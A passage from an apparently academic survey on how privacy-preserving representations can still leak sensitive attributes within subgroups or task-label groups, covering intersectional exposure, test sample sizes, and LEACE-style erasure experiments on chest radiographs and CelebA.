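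Each group's own chance level matters because raw accuracy can make the wrong group look exposed. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022) describes an attack on a model that predicts income from census records, where the attacker knows everything about a person except marital status. The attack gave the right status for 85.9% of the 11,486 women and 62.4% of the 23,736 men, but this gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model exposed women more. Against another model trained on the same data, the attack answered "single" for all but 62 of the 26,449 people with low incomes, and "married" for all but 64 of the 8,773 with high incomes. An attack that follows income this closely will call most women single, since few women in these records earn over $50,000. If 86% of the women were unmarried, always answering "single" would be just as accurate without the model.

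The groups themselves can be of several kinds:

| The group shares | Example when sex is hidden | What the attacker has to beat |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden attribute | Women | The probability of "woman" that someone without R would assume |
| Another attribute | People over 65 | Always guessing the more common sex among people over 65 |
| Several attributes | Black people over 65 | Always guessing the more common sex among Black people over 65 |

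Adv(g) does not apply to groups defined by the hidden attribute, because everyone in such a group has the same S. A custodian can instead compare the probabilities an attacker gives to each person's true answer before and after seeing R. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a certain diagnosis, and R contains a mark that appears for five of those 50 and for nobody else. The attacker's balanced accuracy is only 55%. For patients with the diagnosis, the average probability of the true answer rises from 5% to 14%, and the attacker can be certain of the diagnosis for five of them. For everyone else, it rises from 95% to 95.5%. The average rise is therefore about 19 times as large for patients with the diagnosis.

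The number of groups grows quickly when attributes are combined. Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, count the groups defined by k two-valued attributes. There are 2k groups if each attribute is taken alone and 2^k if all of them are combined. If a group may also leave some attributes open, as "Black people of any age" does, there are 3^k, including the whole population. Their dataset of tweets has labels for each author's gender, age, location and race, so the three counts are 8, 16 and 81.

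### A low average with an exposed minority

Suppose an attacker tries to predict a sensitive attribute for 1,000 people, and its two values are equally common in every group. If the attacker is right about 50% of a majority of 900 people and 90% of a minority of 100, it gets 450 + 90 = 540 correct answers, or 54%. The attribute is exposed for most of the minority, but many readers would take 54% to mean that the representation hides it almost completely. With Elazar and Goldberg's best encoder, the attacker's accuracy for race was similar, at 54.8%. The attacker could have been right 54.8% of the time on every kind of tweet, or about 90% of the time on one-eighth of the tweets while guessing on the rest.

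The smaller the group, the less its exposure affects the attacker's average accuracy. If the attacker guesses at random for everyone else, a group that makes up a share w of the population and has attack accuracy a raises overall accuracy by w(a − 0.5). If w is 2% and the group's attribute is completely exposed, overall accuracy rises from 50% to 51%.

An attacker's better results in one group can also cancel out worse results in another. An attacker who is right about 60% of the people in one city and 40% of those in another of the same size scores 50% overall. Anyone who knows which city a person lives in can reverse the answers for the second city and be right 60% of the time in both. An AUC of 0.5 can hide the same problem, as He and colleagues point out. In *Disparate Vulnerability* (2019), Yaghini, Kulynych and colleagues found this problem in membership attacks, which may look no better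 than random guessing over the whole population while some subgroups remain vulnerable.

An attacker can choose to attack only the most exposed groups. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz, 2025) presents a way to find these groups without knowing anyone's sensitive attribute. The attacker submits each person's record to a trained model several times, changing only the sensitive value, and observes how the model's confidence shifts. The pattern of shifts differs between groups, so the attacker can use it to decide which groups to target. Attacks on those groups were substantially more accurate than attacks on everyone. Someone who holds representations and some labels can find the exposed groups more easily, by setting aside part of the labelled data and checking the attacker's accuracy on each group.

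### Two attributes that are hidden separately but not together

Sometimes every group is exposed and the test on the whole population still finds nothing. Suppose a population has two recorded races and two recorded sexes, with equal numbers in all four combinations, and R is a single number:

| Person | R |
|---|---|
| Black man | 1 |
| White woman | 1 |
| Black woman | 0 |
| White man | 0 |

If the custodian writes sex and race as bits, with man and Black as 1, then R records only whether the two bits match. Half of the men have R = 1, and so do half of the women, half of the Black people and half of the white people. An adversary that predicts either sex or race from R can therefore do no better than give everyone a probability of 0.5. Its log-loss is then 0.693, the value that indicates perfect hiding, so training against both adversaries does not push the encoder to change R, however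 powerful they are.

But anyone who knows a person's sex can determine their race from R without error. The advantage for race is 0 in the whole population and 1 within each sex. Recipients often know a person's sex from a first name or another file. They may also find it elsewhere in the representation if the custodian tried to hide only race. In that case, a nonlinear adversary for race could learn to combine the two pieces of information, but a linear one could not.

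An adversary that predicts which of the four combinations a person has would detect the problem. Without R, the four are equally likely and the log-loss is 1.386; with R, it falls to 0.693. This remedy needs labels for both attributes on the same people, and the number of combinations grows with every attribute added.

The example adapts one that Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) use in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Their classifier approves only Black men and white women. It approves 50% of men, 50% of women, 50% of Black people and 50% of white people, so it looks fair on either attribute alone, yet it rejects every Black woman and every white man. They call this fairness gerrymandering. It applies directly to privacy because a decision that others can see is itself a representation with one number in it.

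In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested whether classifiers treat combined subgroups unequally even when no one intends it. They trained classifiers on four data sets of 396 to 2,053 records each, requiring equal false positive rates for groups defined by single attributes. The classifiers often still treated groups defined by combinations of attributes unequally. This is good evidence that fixing attributes one by one can leave combinations unprotected, but the study measured unequal errors in decisions, not whether a hidden attribute could be recovered.

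Their measure also gives little weight to failures in small groups, because it multiplies the gap in a group's false positive rate by the share of people who belong to the group and have a negative label. If that share is 2%, a gap of 50 percentage points counts as 0.01, which is within the range of limits they tried (0 to 0.03). A data custodian who applied this measure to privacy could approve a representation that completely exposes a small minority.

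A custodian also cannot demand equal protection for every conceivable group. Kearns and colleagues note that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the people it misclassified, if they count as a group. Similarly, any attacker that is ever right would count as having exposed the group of people it was right about. The custodian therefore has to define the groups using attributes chosen before seeing the attack's results.

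### How many people a test needs

An attacker's accuracy is hard to measure precisely in a small group. If the true accuracy in a group is p and the test includes n of its members, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an attacker who guesses blindly about 100 people, the standard error is 5 points, so the measured accuracy will fall within about 10 points of 50% in 95 tests out of 100. A score of 58% in such a group is therefore not evidence of leakage, and the test could also miss a true accuracy of 58%. The margin shrinks to about 3 points with 900 people and to 1 point with nearly 10,000. In the worked example, the 90% accuracy on 100 members of the minority is far outside the margin, but a test of that size could fail to detect a smaller weakness.

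The margin of error is wider when the attribute is rare. If only 10 of the 100 people have it, half of the balanced accuracy depends on those 10, and the margin is about 16 points either way.

Combining attributes quickly leaves few people in each subgroup. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) notes that the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, which reduces statistical power. Ten attributes with two values each define 1,024 combinations, so a test on 10,000 people would have fewer than 10 per combination on average. Kearns and colleagues point out, however, that the data needed to estimate 2^d averages to within a fixed error grows only in proportion to d. This applies to averages over the whole data set, such as the share of all people who are in a given group and whose attribute the attacker guessed correctly. Measuring the attacker's accuracy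 within a tiny group still requires testing enough of its members. In their analysis, computation is the harder problem, because no efficient method is likely to find the worst-treated subgroup in every case.

Searching for the worst-protected group can make protection look worse than it is. Suppose a representation hides the attribute perfectly, and a custodian tests 16 groups of 100 people. The highest of the 16 scores will average about 59% by chance alone. Picking the strongest of several attackers has a similar effect, though a smaller one if the attackers make similar mistakes. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports the best of four kinds of attacker on protected face representations. A custodian can avoid this error by choosing the worst group and the best attacker on one set of people and measuring them on another.

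Suleymanov and colleagues faced this problem with a credit data set of 1,000 people. They averaged their results over 20 runs and checked them against attacks that do not need to estimate a distribution for each subgroup. Averaging reduces the effect of randomness in training, but every run used the same 1,000 people, so it gives little evidence of whether the results would hold for others. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025), which audits models trained with differential privacy, reports that estimates for individuals can be far off while averages over groups are reliable. Groups are therefore a sensible unit for testing if they are large enough.

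### Causes of uneven protection

Researchers have suggested several reasons why adversarial training might protect some groups less than others, and more follow from how the training works. Some of these reasons have much stronger evidence than others.

| Possible cause | Status |
|---|---|
| The loss is an average, so small groups have little influence on it | Derived |
| Rare features get few training updates | Pattern measured in tweets, explanation conjectured |
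| A feature points opposite ways in different groups | Derived |
| The attribute is more closely tied to the task label in some groups | Measured in trained predictors, not in representations |
| The training data lacks a group or its labels | Derived, with one supporting experiment |
| Training settles on the largest subgroup | Conjectured |

**The loss is an average.** Each group contributes to D in proportion to its size. For a group that makes up a share w of the training data,

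D = w·D(group) + (1 − w)·D(everyone else)

A group that makes up 2% of the data therefore accounts for about 2% of D. It also accounts for about 2% of the reconstruction error, so its small share of D does not by itself put it at a disadvantage. If the encoder could treat each group separately, the two shares would cancel, and a small group would get the same balance between hiding and accuracy as a large one.

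But an encoder uses the same weights for every group. Suppose S is balanced and a feature reveals it completely, but only for the 2% group. Suppose also that dropping the feature would raise the average reconstruction error by 0.05. Dropping it would lower D by only 0.02 × 0.693 ≈ 0.014, so training keeps the feature unless β is above 3.6. If the feature revealed S for everyone, dropping it would lower D by 0.693, and training would drop it at any β above 0.07.

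The adversary also trains on few records from a small group. If a group makes up 2% of the data, a random batch of 100 records contains two of its members on average, and 13% of batches contain none. Some developers balance the batches, but usually only by the hidden attribute. Öztürk and colleagues filled each batch with equal numbers of people for every value of the attribute they wanted to remove, and Ganhör and colleagues repeated women's records for the same reason. A batch that is half women and half men can still include only two people from a small ethnic minority.

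**Rare features get few updates.** Elazar and Goldberg gave this explanation for why attackers could still detect race in their encoded tweets. They trained the encoder and its adversary ten times from different random starting points, and trained a new attacker each time. For 776 of the 10,000 test tweets, at least nine of the ten attackers identified the author's race correctly. If all ten had been right 56% of the time, independently and on every kind of tweet, there would have been only about 270 such tweets. So the leakage was concentrated in particular tweets, as in the example with the exposed minority.

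Elazar and Goldberg then compared the words in the consistently classified tweets with the words in tweets on which the attackers split evenly. They excluded words that appeared in both sets and counted how often the rest occurred in the training data. The words from the consistently classified tweets were significantly rarer. They hypothesize that a rare word strongly associated with one group appears in too few training updates for adversarial training to remove the association.

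One weakness of the comparison is that the second set was probably much larger than the first, because ten attackers who are close to guessing will split evenly on about a quarter of the tweets. A common word is likely to appear in the larger set, which removes it from the comparison. The words found only in the smaller set would therefore tend to be rarer, whatever the cause.

Another of their experiments suggests that rare words can explain only part of the leakage. The encoder has a table of word vectors and a recurrent network that reads them in order. Elazar and Goldberg started with a well-protected encoder, from which an attacker could identify race 54.8% of the time, and replaced each part in turn with the same part from an unprotected encoder. The attacker reached 59.3% with the unprotected word vectors and 67.8% with the unprotected recurrent network. Most of the leakage therefore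 came from the network that combines the words. Extending the rare-word explanation to small groups of people is also an inference, though a natural one, since a word that only a small community uses will usually be rare in the data.

**The same feature can indicate a different sex in each group.** Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany. In a data set with equal numbers of people from both countries, the name has almost no overall relationship with sex, so a linear adversary trained on everyone will give it a weight near zero. Training then doesn't push the encoder to remove the name, and a recipient who knows the country can usually infer the sex of anyone called Andrea. A nonlinear adversary can learn the connection if the representation also contains the country. If the country is hidden too, no adversary that predicts only sex can find it. The matching code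 for sex and race is the extreme form of this problem. It shows that the problem can occur, but not how often.

**The attribute is more closely tied to the task label in some groups.** Kabir and colleagues tested this by sampling census records to set the correlation between marital status and income separately for men and women, then training a neural network to predict income from each sample. Over nine scenarios, they raised the correlation among women while lowering it among men. The attacks on marital status did better in whichever group had the stronger correlation.

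*Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* had earlier tested two other explanations for such gaps, but neither accounted for all of them. The attack could collect reliable training examples for about the same share of women as men. The model was more accurate for women (92.4%) than for men (81.4%), which matched the gap between the sexes but did not explain the gaps between races.

In both studies the attacker queries a finished model and knows the person's other details, including the true income label, so the results do not apply directly to an attacker who has only R. The mechanism should still apply, because an encoder trained to predict a label keeps the features that help predict it, and in a group where S is closely tied to the label, those features also reveal more about S.

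**The training data may lack a group or its labels.** Adversarial training cannot make the encoder hide an attribute that never varies in the training data, as in Song and Shmatikov's test with faces of a single race. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when a hospital leaves the attribute blank for some patients, because those patients add nothing to D.

Data preparation can unintentionally exclude people. Elazar and Goldberg kept only tweets that an earlier method had assigned to one of two racial categories with more than 80% confidence. The second dataset they used left out people whose gender was unclear from their name and photograph. These choices are reasonable for an experiment, but the results don't show how well the method protects the people left out, because their data was used in neither training nor testing.

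**Training may settle on the largest subgroup.** Kenfack, Arapov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Fairness of Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, warn that an adversarial method that removes gender might concentrate on women who are not pregnant, the larger subgroup. Unfairness between men and women would then become unfairness between pregnant and non-pregnant women. They did not test this on an encoder. They experimented on image generators, each trained against a classifier that tries to tell generated images from real ones. When half of the training images were white digits on black and half were black digits on white, most generators still produced far more of one kind than the other.

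This is weak evidence about hiding attributes, because a generator can leave out a kind of image altogether, whereas an encoder has to produce a representation for every person it receives. The warning is still plausible, since the averaging described above gives the larger subgroup more influence, but the paper does not show how large the effect would be.

### Attackers are short of data too

Most of these causes put small groups at a disadvantage, but small groups are also harder to attack. An attacker who trains on a random sample of labelled people will have few examples from a 2% group, just as the adversary did. Suppose a representation has 4,096 yes-or-no features, and only one is related to S, matching it for 80% of the group's members. With labels for five members, the attacker will find about 256 unrelated features that perfectly match or oppose S by chance, and cannot pick out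 the useful one. With labels for 100 members, the useful feature stands out, because an unrelated one almost never matches 80 times.

An attacker's data is less useful when it comes from a population unlike the target's. Kabir and colleagues gave attackers between 100 and 5,000 labelled records and varied how common the sensitive value was in them. When it was much rarer than in the target data, the attackers did worse than attacks that only queried the model, however many records they had. Kabir and colleagues also consider it unrealistic for an outsider to obtain data that matches the target population group by group.

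Ready-made attack tools can also be unreliable on minorities. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) cites Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that programs for recognising gender from photographs misclassified roughly 30% of darker-skinned women, the highest error rate of any group. Someone who used such a program to infer gender would therefore learn the least about darker-skinned women.

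The encoder may also store less about small groups, because the reconstruction error is also an average. Pujol and Machanvajjala (2021), in *Equity and Privacy*, review evidence that privacy methods in general reduce the usefulness of data most for small groups. An extreme case is Holikachuk, an Alaskan language with five known speakers, where any method that protects the speakers has to erase the fact that they speak it. Because a group can be well protected while the data are of little use to it, a custodian should measure utility as well as leakage for each group.

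Membership attacks seem to show the opposite pattern. Suleymanov and colleagues cite earlier studies in which underrepresented groups were often easier to attack. But those attacks exploit differences in how a model treats its training records and new ones. A group can be more vulnerable to them even if its members' sensitive attributes are no easier to infer from R.

Once the custodian releases the representations, they can't change, but an attacker can keep collecting labels for a group of particular interest. A clinic that mainly treats one minority might have hundreds of labelled patients from a group that made up 2% of the custodian's training data, while an outsider with a random sample of the population might have ten. The group could then be well protected against the outsider but badly exposed to the clinic, so the custodian has to test each group with an attacker that has plenty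 of labelled examples from it.

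## Attributes hidden overall but visible within groups

The task label also divides people into groups, and attackers often know it. A hospital that receives radiograph representations to study pneumothorax usually gets the diagnoses too, because it needs them to train a classifier. It can then look for a sensitive attribute among patients who share a diagnosis. In November 2026, He and colleagues proved that if the attribute is linked to the diagnosis, a representation that hides the attribute across all patients but still carries information about the diagnosis must reveal the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis.

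### What the task label gives away on its own

Imputation works best when Y = 1 is much more common in one attribute group than in the other. Let π₁ be the share of people with S = 1 who have Y = 1, π₀ the same share among people with S = 0, and Δ = π₁ − π₀.

An attacker who knows only Y can use it as a score. Take a random person with S = 1 and a random person with S = 0. The first has the higher score with probability π₁(1 − π₀) and the lower score with probability π₀(1 − π₁). Otherwise they tie, which counts as half a success. The AUC is therefore

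½ + ½·[π₁(1 − π₀) − π₀(1 − π₁)] = ½ + Δ/2

If Δ is negative, the attacker reverses the scores, so the best AUC the attacker can get from the label alone is ½ + |Δ|/2. He and colleagues call this the imputation ceiling.

Their main example uses 19,237 chest radiographs from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The task is to detect pneumothorax, and the sensitive attribute is whether the image shows a chest tube.

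| | Chest tube | No chest tube | Share with a tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 | 39.2% |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 | 1.1% |
| Share with pneumothorax | 88.1% | 10.9% | |

Here Δ is 0.771, so the ceiling is 0.886. Overall, 7.4% of the images show a tube. Someone who learns that an image shows a pneumothorax can raise the estimated chance of a tube to 39.2% without using any representation.

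Jayaraman and Evans (2022) introduced the idea of subtracting this kind of guess in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* Their guess uses everything the attacker already knows about a person, not just the task label. They tested published attacks that query a trained model to fill in a missing field. In three of four tests, always guessing the most common value was more accurate than three of the attacks.

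Conditional leakage is the information R gives about the sensitive attribute to someone who already knows Y. He and colleagues measure it by computing an attacker's AUC separately among people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0. They then average the two AUCs, weighting each by the number of pairs in that group made up of one person with the attribute and one without. A result of 0.5 means this attacker did no better than chance.

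### Why full independence forces conditional leakage

The proof starts by assuming that there is no conditional leakage, so among people with the same Y, R follows the same distribution whether S is 1 or 0. The probability that R = r is p₁(r) among people with Y = 1 and p₀(r) among people with Y = 0.

People with S = 1 are a mixture. A share π₁ of them have Y = 1, and the rest have Y = 0. The same is true of people with S = 0, with a share of π₀. This gives

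P(R = r | S = 1) = π₁·p₁(r) + (1 − π₁)·p₀(r)

P(R = r | S = 0) = π₀·p₁(r) + (1 − π₀)·p₀(r)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

Δ·(p₁(r) − p₀(r))

If R is independent of S, this difference is zero for every r. Because S and Y are associated, Δ is not zero, so p₁(r) must equal p₀(r) for every r. R then carries no information about Y. Therefore, a representation that is independent of S and carries information about Y must have conditional leakage.

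A small example shows where the attribute reappears. Suppose 100 people have S = 1, and 80 of them have a disease. Another 100 have S = 0, and 20 of them have the disease. R is a single flag.

| | Flag raised | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| S = 1, disease | 50 | 30 |
| S = 1, no disease | 0 | 20 |
| S = 0, disease | 20 | 0 |
| S = 0, no disease | 30 | 50 |

Half of each attribute group has the flag, so the flag is independent of S. It also helps predict the disease, because 70% of people with the disease have the flag, compared with 30% of the others. But every sick person without the flag has S = 1, and every healthy person with the flag has S = 0.

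The same algebra gives a minimum size for the leak. Let T be the advantage of the best predictor of Y from R among people with S = 0, and let Adv(Y = 1) and Adv(Y = 0) be the best attacker's advantage for S within each label. If R is independent of S, then

π₁·Adv(Y = 1) + (1 − π₁)·Adv(Y = 0) ≥ |Δ|·T

In the example, Δ is 0.6 and T is 0.625, so the left side must be at least 0.375, and it is exactly that. With the rates in the radiographs and a T of 0.8, the average advantage would be at least 0.62. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could then detect a tube with a balanced accuracy of about 81%.

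The proof doesn't depend on how R was made, so the result applies even to a perfect adversarial autoencoder, which hides S by making R independent of it. The bound is weaker for a real encoder that still leaks some of S overall, because its overall advantage, Adv, is subtracted from the right side of the inequality. So the better an encoder hides S overall, the more it has to reveal within labels.

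If Δ is zero, the proof forces nothing, but conditional leakage can still occur, as the matching code for sex and race showed.

### The conflict between group averages

A weaker form of the conflict applies to linear guardedness, which requires only that R have the same average in both attribute groups. Let q be the share of people with Y = 1. Let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of R among people with Y = 1 and Y = 0, and let ρ₁ and ρ₀ be the shares of those two groups with S = 1. Let c₁ and c₀ be the covariances of R and S within each label. The law of total covariance then says

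Cov(R, S) = q·c₁ + (1 − q)·c₀ + q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)

The first two terms measure the link between R and S among people who share a label. The last term measures the link that arises through the label, because both R and S differ between sick and healthy people.

Linear guardedness makes the left side zero. If S and Y are associated, and sick and healthy people still differ in their average R, the last term is not zero, so at least one of c₁ and c₀ must be non-zero to cancel it. A linear attacker who knows Y can then learn something about S. In the flag example, the last term is 0.06 and both c₁ and c₀ are −0.06.

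A cleverer linear edit can't avoid this. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) derive an edit that equalises the group averages without changing the covariance of R and Y. Preserving that covariance keeps m₁ − m₀ away from zero, which guarantees the leak within labels. They also prove that an unregularised linear classifier trained after this edit makes the same predictions as one trained after any other linear edit that removes the same directions. In the radiograph study, such classifiers gave nearly identical results with their edit and with LEACE.

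### What LEACE removes

He and colleagues did not train any encoder against an adversary. They tested closed-form erasure, which edits finished representations with a formula. Their main method was LEACE, whose calculation has three steps, as *LEACE* explains:

1. Rescale the representations so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated.
2. Find the direction in which the averages of the two attribute groups differ, and delete each person's component along it.
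3. Undo the rescaling.

The custodian needs labels for S to find the direction, but can then apply the same edit to people whose S it does not know.

A simple example shows how this affects the task. Each patient is a point on a page. Patients with pneumothorax are one unit to the right of patients without it, and patients with a tube are one unit above patients without one. In this example, 80% of the patients with a tube have pneumothorax, and 20% of the others do. The average patient with a tube is therefore 0.6 units to the right of the average patient without one, as well as one unit above. LEACE removes the direction between these two averages, which leaves one number per patient, the horizontal position minus 0.6 times the vertical position.

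| Patient | Position on the page (right, up) | After LEACE | After the task-conditional edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, tube | (1, 1) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Pneumothorax, no tube | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| No pneumothorax, tube | (0, 1) | −0.6 | 0 |
| No pneumothorax, no tube | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

After LEACE, patients with and without a tube both average 0.2, but among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube are always 0.6 lower. Diagnosis also becomes harder to predict, because a patient with both conditions now differs from a patient with neither by only 0.4, whereas the two diagnoses used to be a full unit apart.

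The sketch also shows how a standard audit can fail. A linear attacker who sees only the remaining number has an AUC of at most 0.64, well below the ceiling of 0.80, so the custodian might conclude that R adds no information beyond the diagnosis. But an attacker who also knows the diagnosis can identify every patient with a tube.

The task-conditional variant, TC-LEACE, compares the two attribute groups separately within each label and deletes the directions in which they differ, of which there are at most two when S and Y are binary. In the sketch it deletes only the vertical direction, so tube and diagnosis no longer interfere. The custodian needs both S and Y to find the directions, but can then apply the same edit to everyone without knowing either. TC-LEACE does not hide S overall, because patients with a tube still average 0.8 and the others 0.2, a gap that exactly matches the difference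 in their rates of pneumothorax.

### Chest tubes in 19,237 radiographs

He and colleagues used RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest radiographs, to compute 768-dimensional representations. They split the data by patient, so the edit, the attacker and the final test used different people. They trained two attackers, a logistic regression and an MLP, on the edited representations. The table gives the result for whichever did better on separate validation images.

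| AUC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, conditional AUC | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, conditional AUC, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, MLP | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The representations edited with LEACE passed both of the usual audits. A linear classifier trained and tested on the records used to fit the edit had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as it always will. An attacker that was not given the diagnosis reached 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886. Yet the conditional AUC was 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797). He and colleagues shuffled the tube labels to see how high an attacker could score by chance, which gave a cut-off of 0.578.

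This result is a strong argument against the audits, but only a partial test of the theorem. The tube was far from hidden overall (AUC 0.804) because LEACE blocks only linear attackers, and much of the conditional leakage was information that LEACE was not designed to remove. The part the theorem predicts is easier to see in a follow-up analysis that fitted the edit to the released records themselves, so that the group averages matched exactly. A logistic regression given the diagnosis still reached an AUC of 0.564 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it. After TC-LEACE, the AUCs were 0.502 and 0.483.

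TC-LEACE mainly helped the task, cutting the linear classifier's loss from 0.176 to 0.042. The improvement was largest for the patients in the sketch's first row. The AUC for telling a treated pneumothorax from an image with neither condition was 0.949 before LEACE, 0.614 after LEACE and 0.887 after TC-LEACE. A recipient who uses an MLP would notice little difference, since its AUC was 0.897 after LEACE and 0.903 after TC-LEACE.

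The tradeoff was weaker protection against an attacker without the diagnosis, whose AUC rose from 0.804 to 0.857. Conditional leakage barely changed, so TC-LEACE gave recipients a better classifier but gave patients no more privacy within a diagnosis. The follow-up analysis is again the exception, with the MLP attacker's conditional AUC at 0.740 after LEACE and 0.655 after TC-LEACE. He and colleagues ran that analysis after seeing their main results, so it needs confirmation.

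Another defence made the problem worse, raising the MLP attacker's conditional AUC on the radiographs from 0.877 to 0.944. It estimates how R changes with the sensitive attribute across all patients and subtracts that change from the representation of every patient who has the attribute. In the sketch, this moves each patient with a tube one unit down, which was needed, but also 0.6 units to the left, which was not. Patients with a tube then sit to the left of others with the same diagnosis.

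The study covers one attribute and one task. Only 170 images show a tube without pneumothorax, about 34 in each test set, yet they account for about half the weight in the conditional AUC. Two other encoders gave broadly similar results, with conditional AUCs of 0.723 and 0.731 for the MLP attacker after LEACE.

### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

He and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, to test whether the strength of the association matters. Each photograph has labels for 40 attributes, such as smiling or wearing glasses. They chose 85 pairs of attributes, using one as the task and the other as the stand-in for S, and repeated the experiment with four encoders. The absolute value of Δ ranged from 0 to 0.684.

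After LEACE, the conditional AUC averaged between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the encoder, and at least 91.5% of the original conditional leakage remained. The attribute was also visible overall. An MLP without the task label did almost exactly as well, with AUCs between 0.863 and 0.903, so any custodian who tried a nonlinear attacker would have seen the problem. The gap between the two kinds of test averaged only 0.003, but most of the pairs were weakly associated, and the gap grew with the association.

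The harm to task performance followed the same pattern. In the sketch, LEACE shrinks the distance between the most common kind of sick patient and the most common kind of healthy one from 1 to 1 − Δ. He and colleagues turned this into a formula that uses the unedited representations to predict a linear classifier's loss. The formula explained 92% to 96% of the variation in that loss, so a custodian can estimate the harm before editing the representations.

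TC-LEACE recovered about two thirds of that loss in the most strongly associated third of the pairs, made little difference in the middle third, and was very slightly worse than LEACE in the weakest third. Across all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Conditional AUC was 0.004 to 0.009 lower than after LEACE, a difference too small to matter in practice to the people photographed.

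### Encoders trained against an adversary

Two other studies come closer to adversarial autoencoders. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, trained networks on photographs of faces, using each of 12 attributes in turn as the task. For each task, they used gradient reversal to hide the attribute that had leaked most. Their attacker received R and the true task label, so its gain over guessing from the label alone measured conditional leakage.

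Gradient reversal reduced leakage of the attribute it targeted, but leakage of another attribute rose, which Stadler and colleagues compare to whack-a-mole. This doesn't contradict He and colleagues, because their theorem applies in full only to an encoder that has reached independence, and nobody checked how close these networks came. Stadler and colleagues also prove that if no input determines its task label with certainty, any representation useful for the task leaks some attribute beyond what the label reveals, however the encoder was trained.

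Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, built a separate LEACE edit for each task label into an encoder that they also trained with gradient reversal. One task was to detect smiling in CelebA, with sex as the hidden attribute. An attacker identified sex with 54.8% accuracy, less than the 58.0% that someone could reach by knowing only whether the person was smiling. Eid and colleagues concluded that R reveals no more about sex than the task prediction does.

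That conclusion does not follow, because a score below the label's own score is compatible with any amount of leakage among people who are all smiling. The reported score for an encoder with no protection was 56.9%, so it would have passed too. The design may still protect people within each label, since the separate edits are meant to do that, but the experiment did not measure it.

### Hiding the attribute overall or beyond the task

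If a custodian's task is linked to the sensitive attribute S, a representation R that is useful for the task cannot fully hide S both overall and within each label group. The custodian has to decide which protection matters more.

The case for hiding only the information about S that goes beyond what Y reveals is strongest when recipients already have Y. They can infer S from Y whatever the custodian does, so removing the link between Y and S reduces accuracy without protecting anyone from them. Stadler and colleagues add that people who use a service must be willing to reveal its result and whatever that result implies. They argue that this fits the principle of purpose limitation in European data protection law, under which an organisation may use data only for the purposes it has specified.

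An adversarial autoencoder can also be trained toward this target. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) train one adversary on people with Y = 0 and another on people with Y = 1. If even the best possible adversaries can't predict S, R reveals nothing about S within either label. The rate of positive decisions based on R then differs between the attribute groups by no more than the rate of positive labels does. Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on error for representations independent of S also no longer applies, because a perfect predictor satisfies the new condition.

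One reason to hide S overall is that some recipients do not have Y. Someone who intercepts the radiograph representations after TC-LEACE can run a pneumothorax classifier on them and use its score to guess who has a tube. For a linear classifier, the AUC of that guess is 0.835. If R were independent of S, no calculation on R would help. Independence also suits a custodian that doesn't know what its recipients will do. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* takes this approach because data distributors serve customers with many different tasks, and a representation that hides S within the labels of one task may expose it within the labels of another.

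Calling imputation harmless also assumes that the attacker already knows how S and Y are related, which Jayaraman and Evans dispute. They had attackers pick the 100 hospital records most likely to belong to Hispanic patients. With 5,000 records to learn from, imputation was right for 62% of its picks, about as good as an attack with full access to a trained model. With only 50 records, imputation was right for 24%, while the attack using the model was right for 50%. The model supplied the population patterns that the attacker lacked, and the patients were exposed either way.

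Stadler and colleagues raise a related objection to their own definition, that people may not realise what others can infer from a task label. In their photographs, the label "attractive" is correlated with recorded sex, so someone who agrees to be rated for attractiveness also reveals something about their sex. They suggest that service providers test whether particularly sensitive attributes can be guessed from the task label and tell users the result.

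The protection therefore depends on who holds the task labels. If the custodian releases diagnoses with the representations, or recipients have their own, an encoder that hides S overall protects patients less than it appears to. If only R leaves the hospital, hiding S overall protects patients from recipients who have no other information. A custodian could also keep R and release only a predicted diagnosis, but the prediction's mistakes can still reveal S. If a classifier has learned to treat a chest tube as a sign of pneumothorax, its false positives will pick out patients who have a tube but no pneumothorax.

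## Experiments that compared protection across groups

No published study appears to have trained an encoder against an adversary and then measured, group by group, how well a new attacker recovers the hidden attribute. Elazar and Goldberg found that leakage was concentrated in particular tweets, but they did not report separate scores for different kinds of author. He et al. scored attackers separately for each diagnosis, but they edited finished radiograph representations with a formula instead of training an encoder. The evidence about groups of people comes from related experiments on recommenders that hide two attributes, classifiers that leak a field of their training records, and programs that disguise voices or faces.

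### Hiding gender and age together

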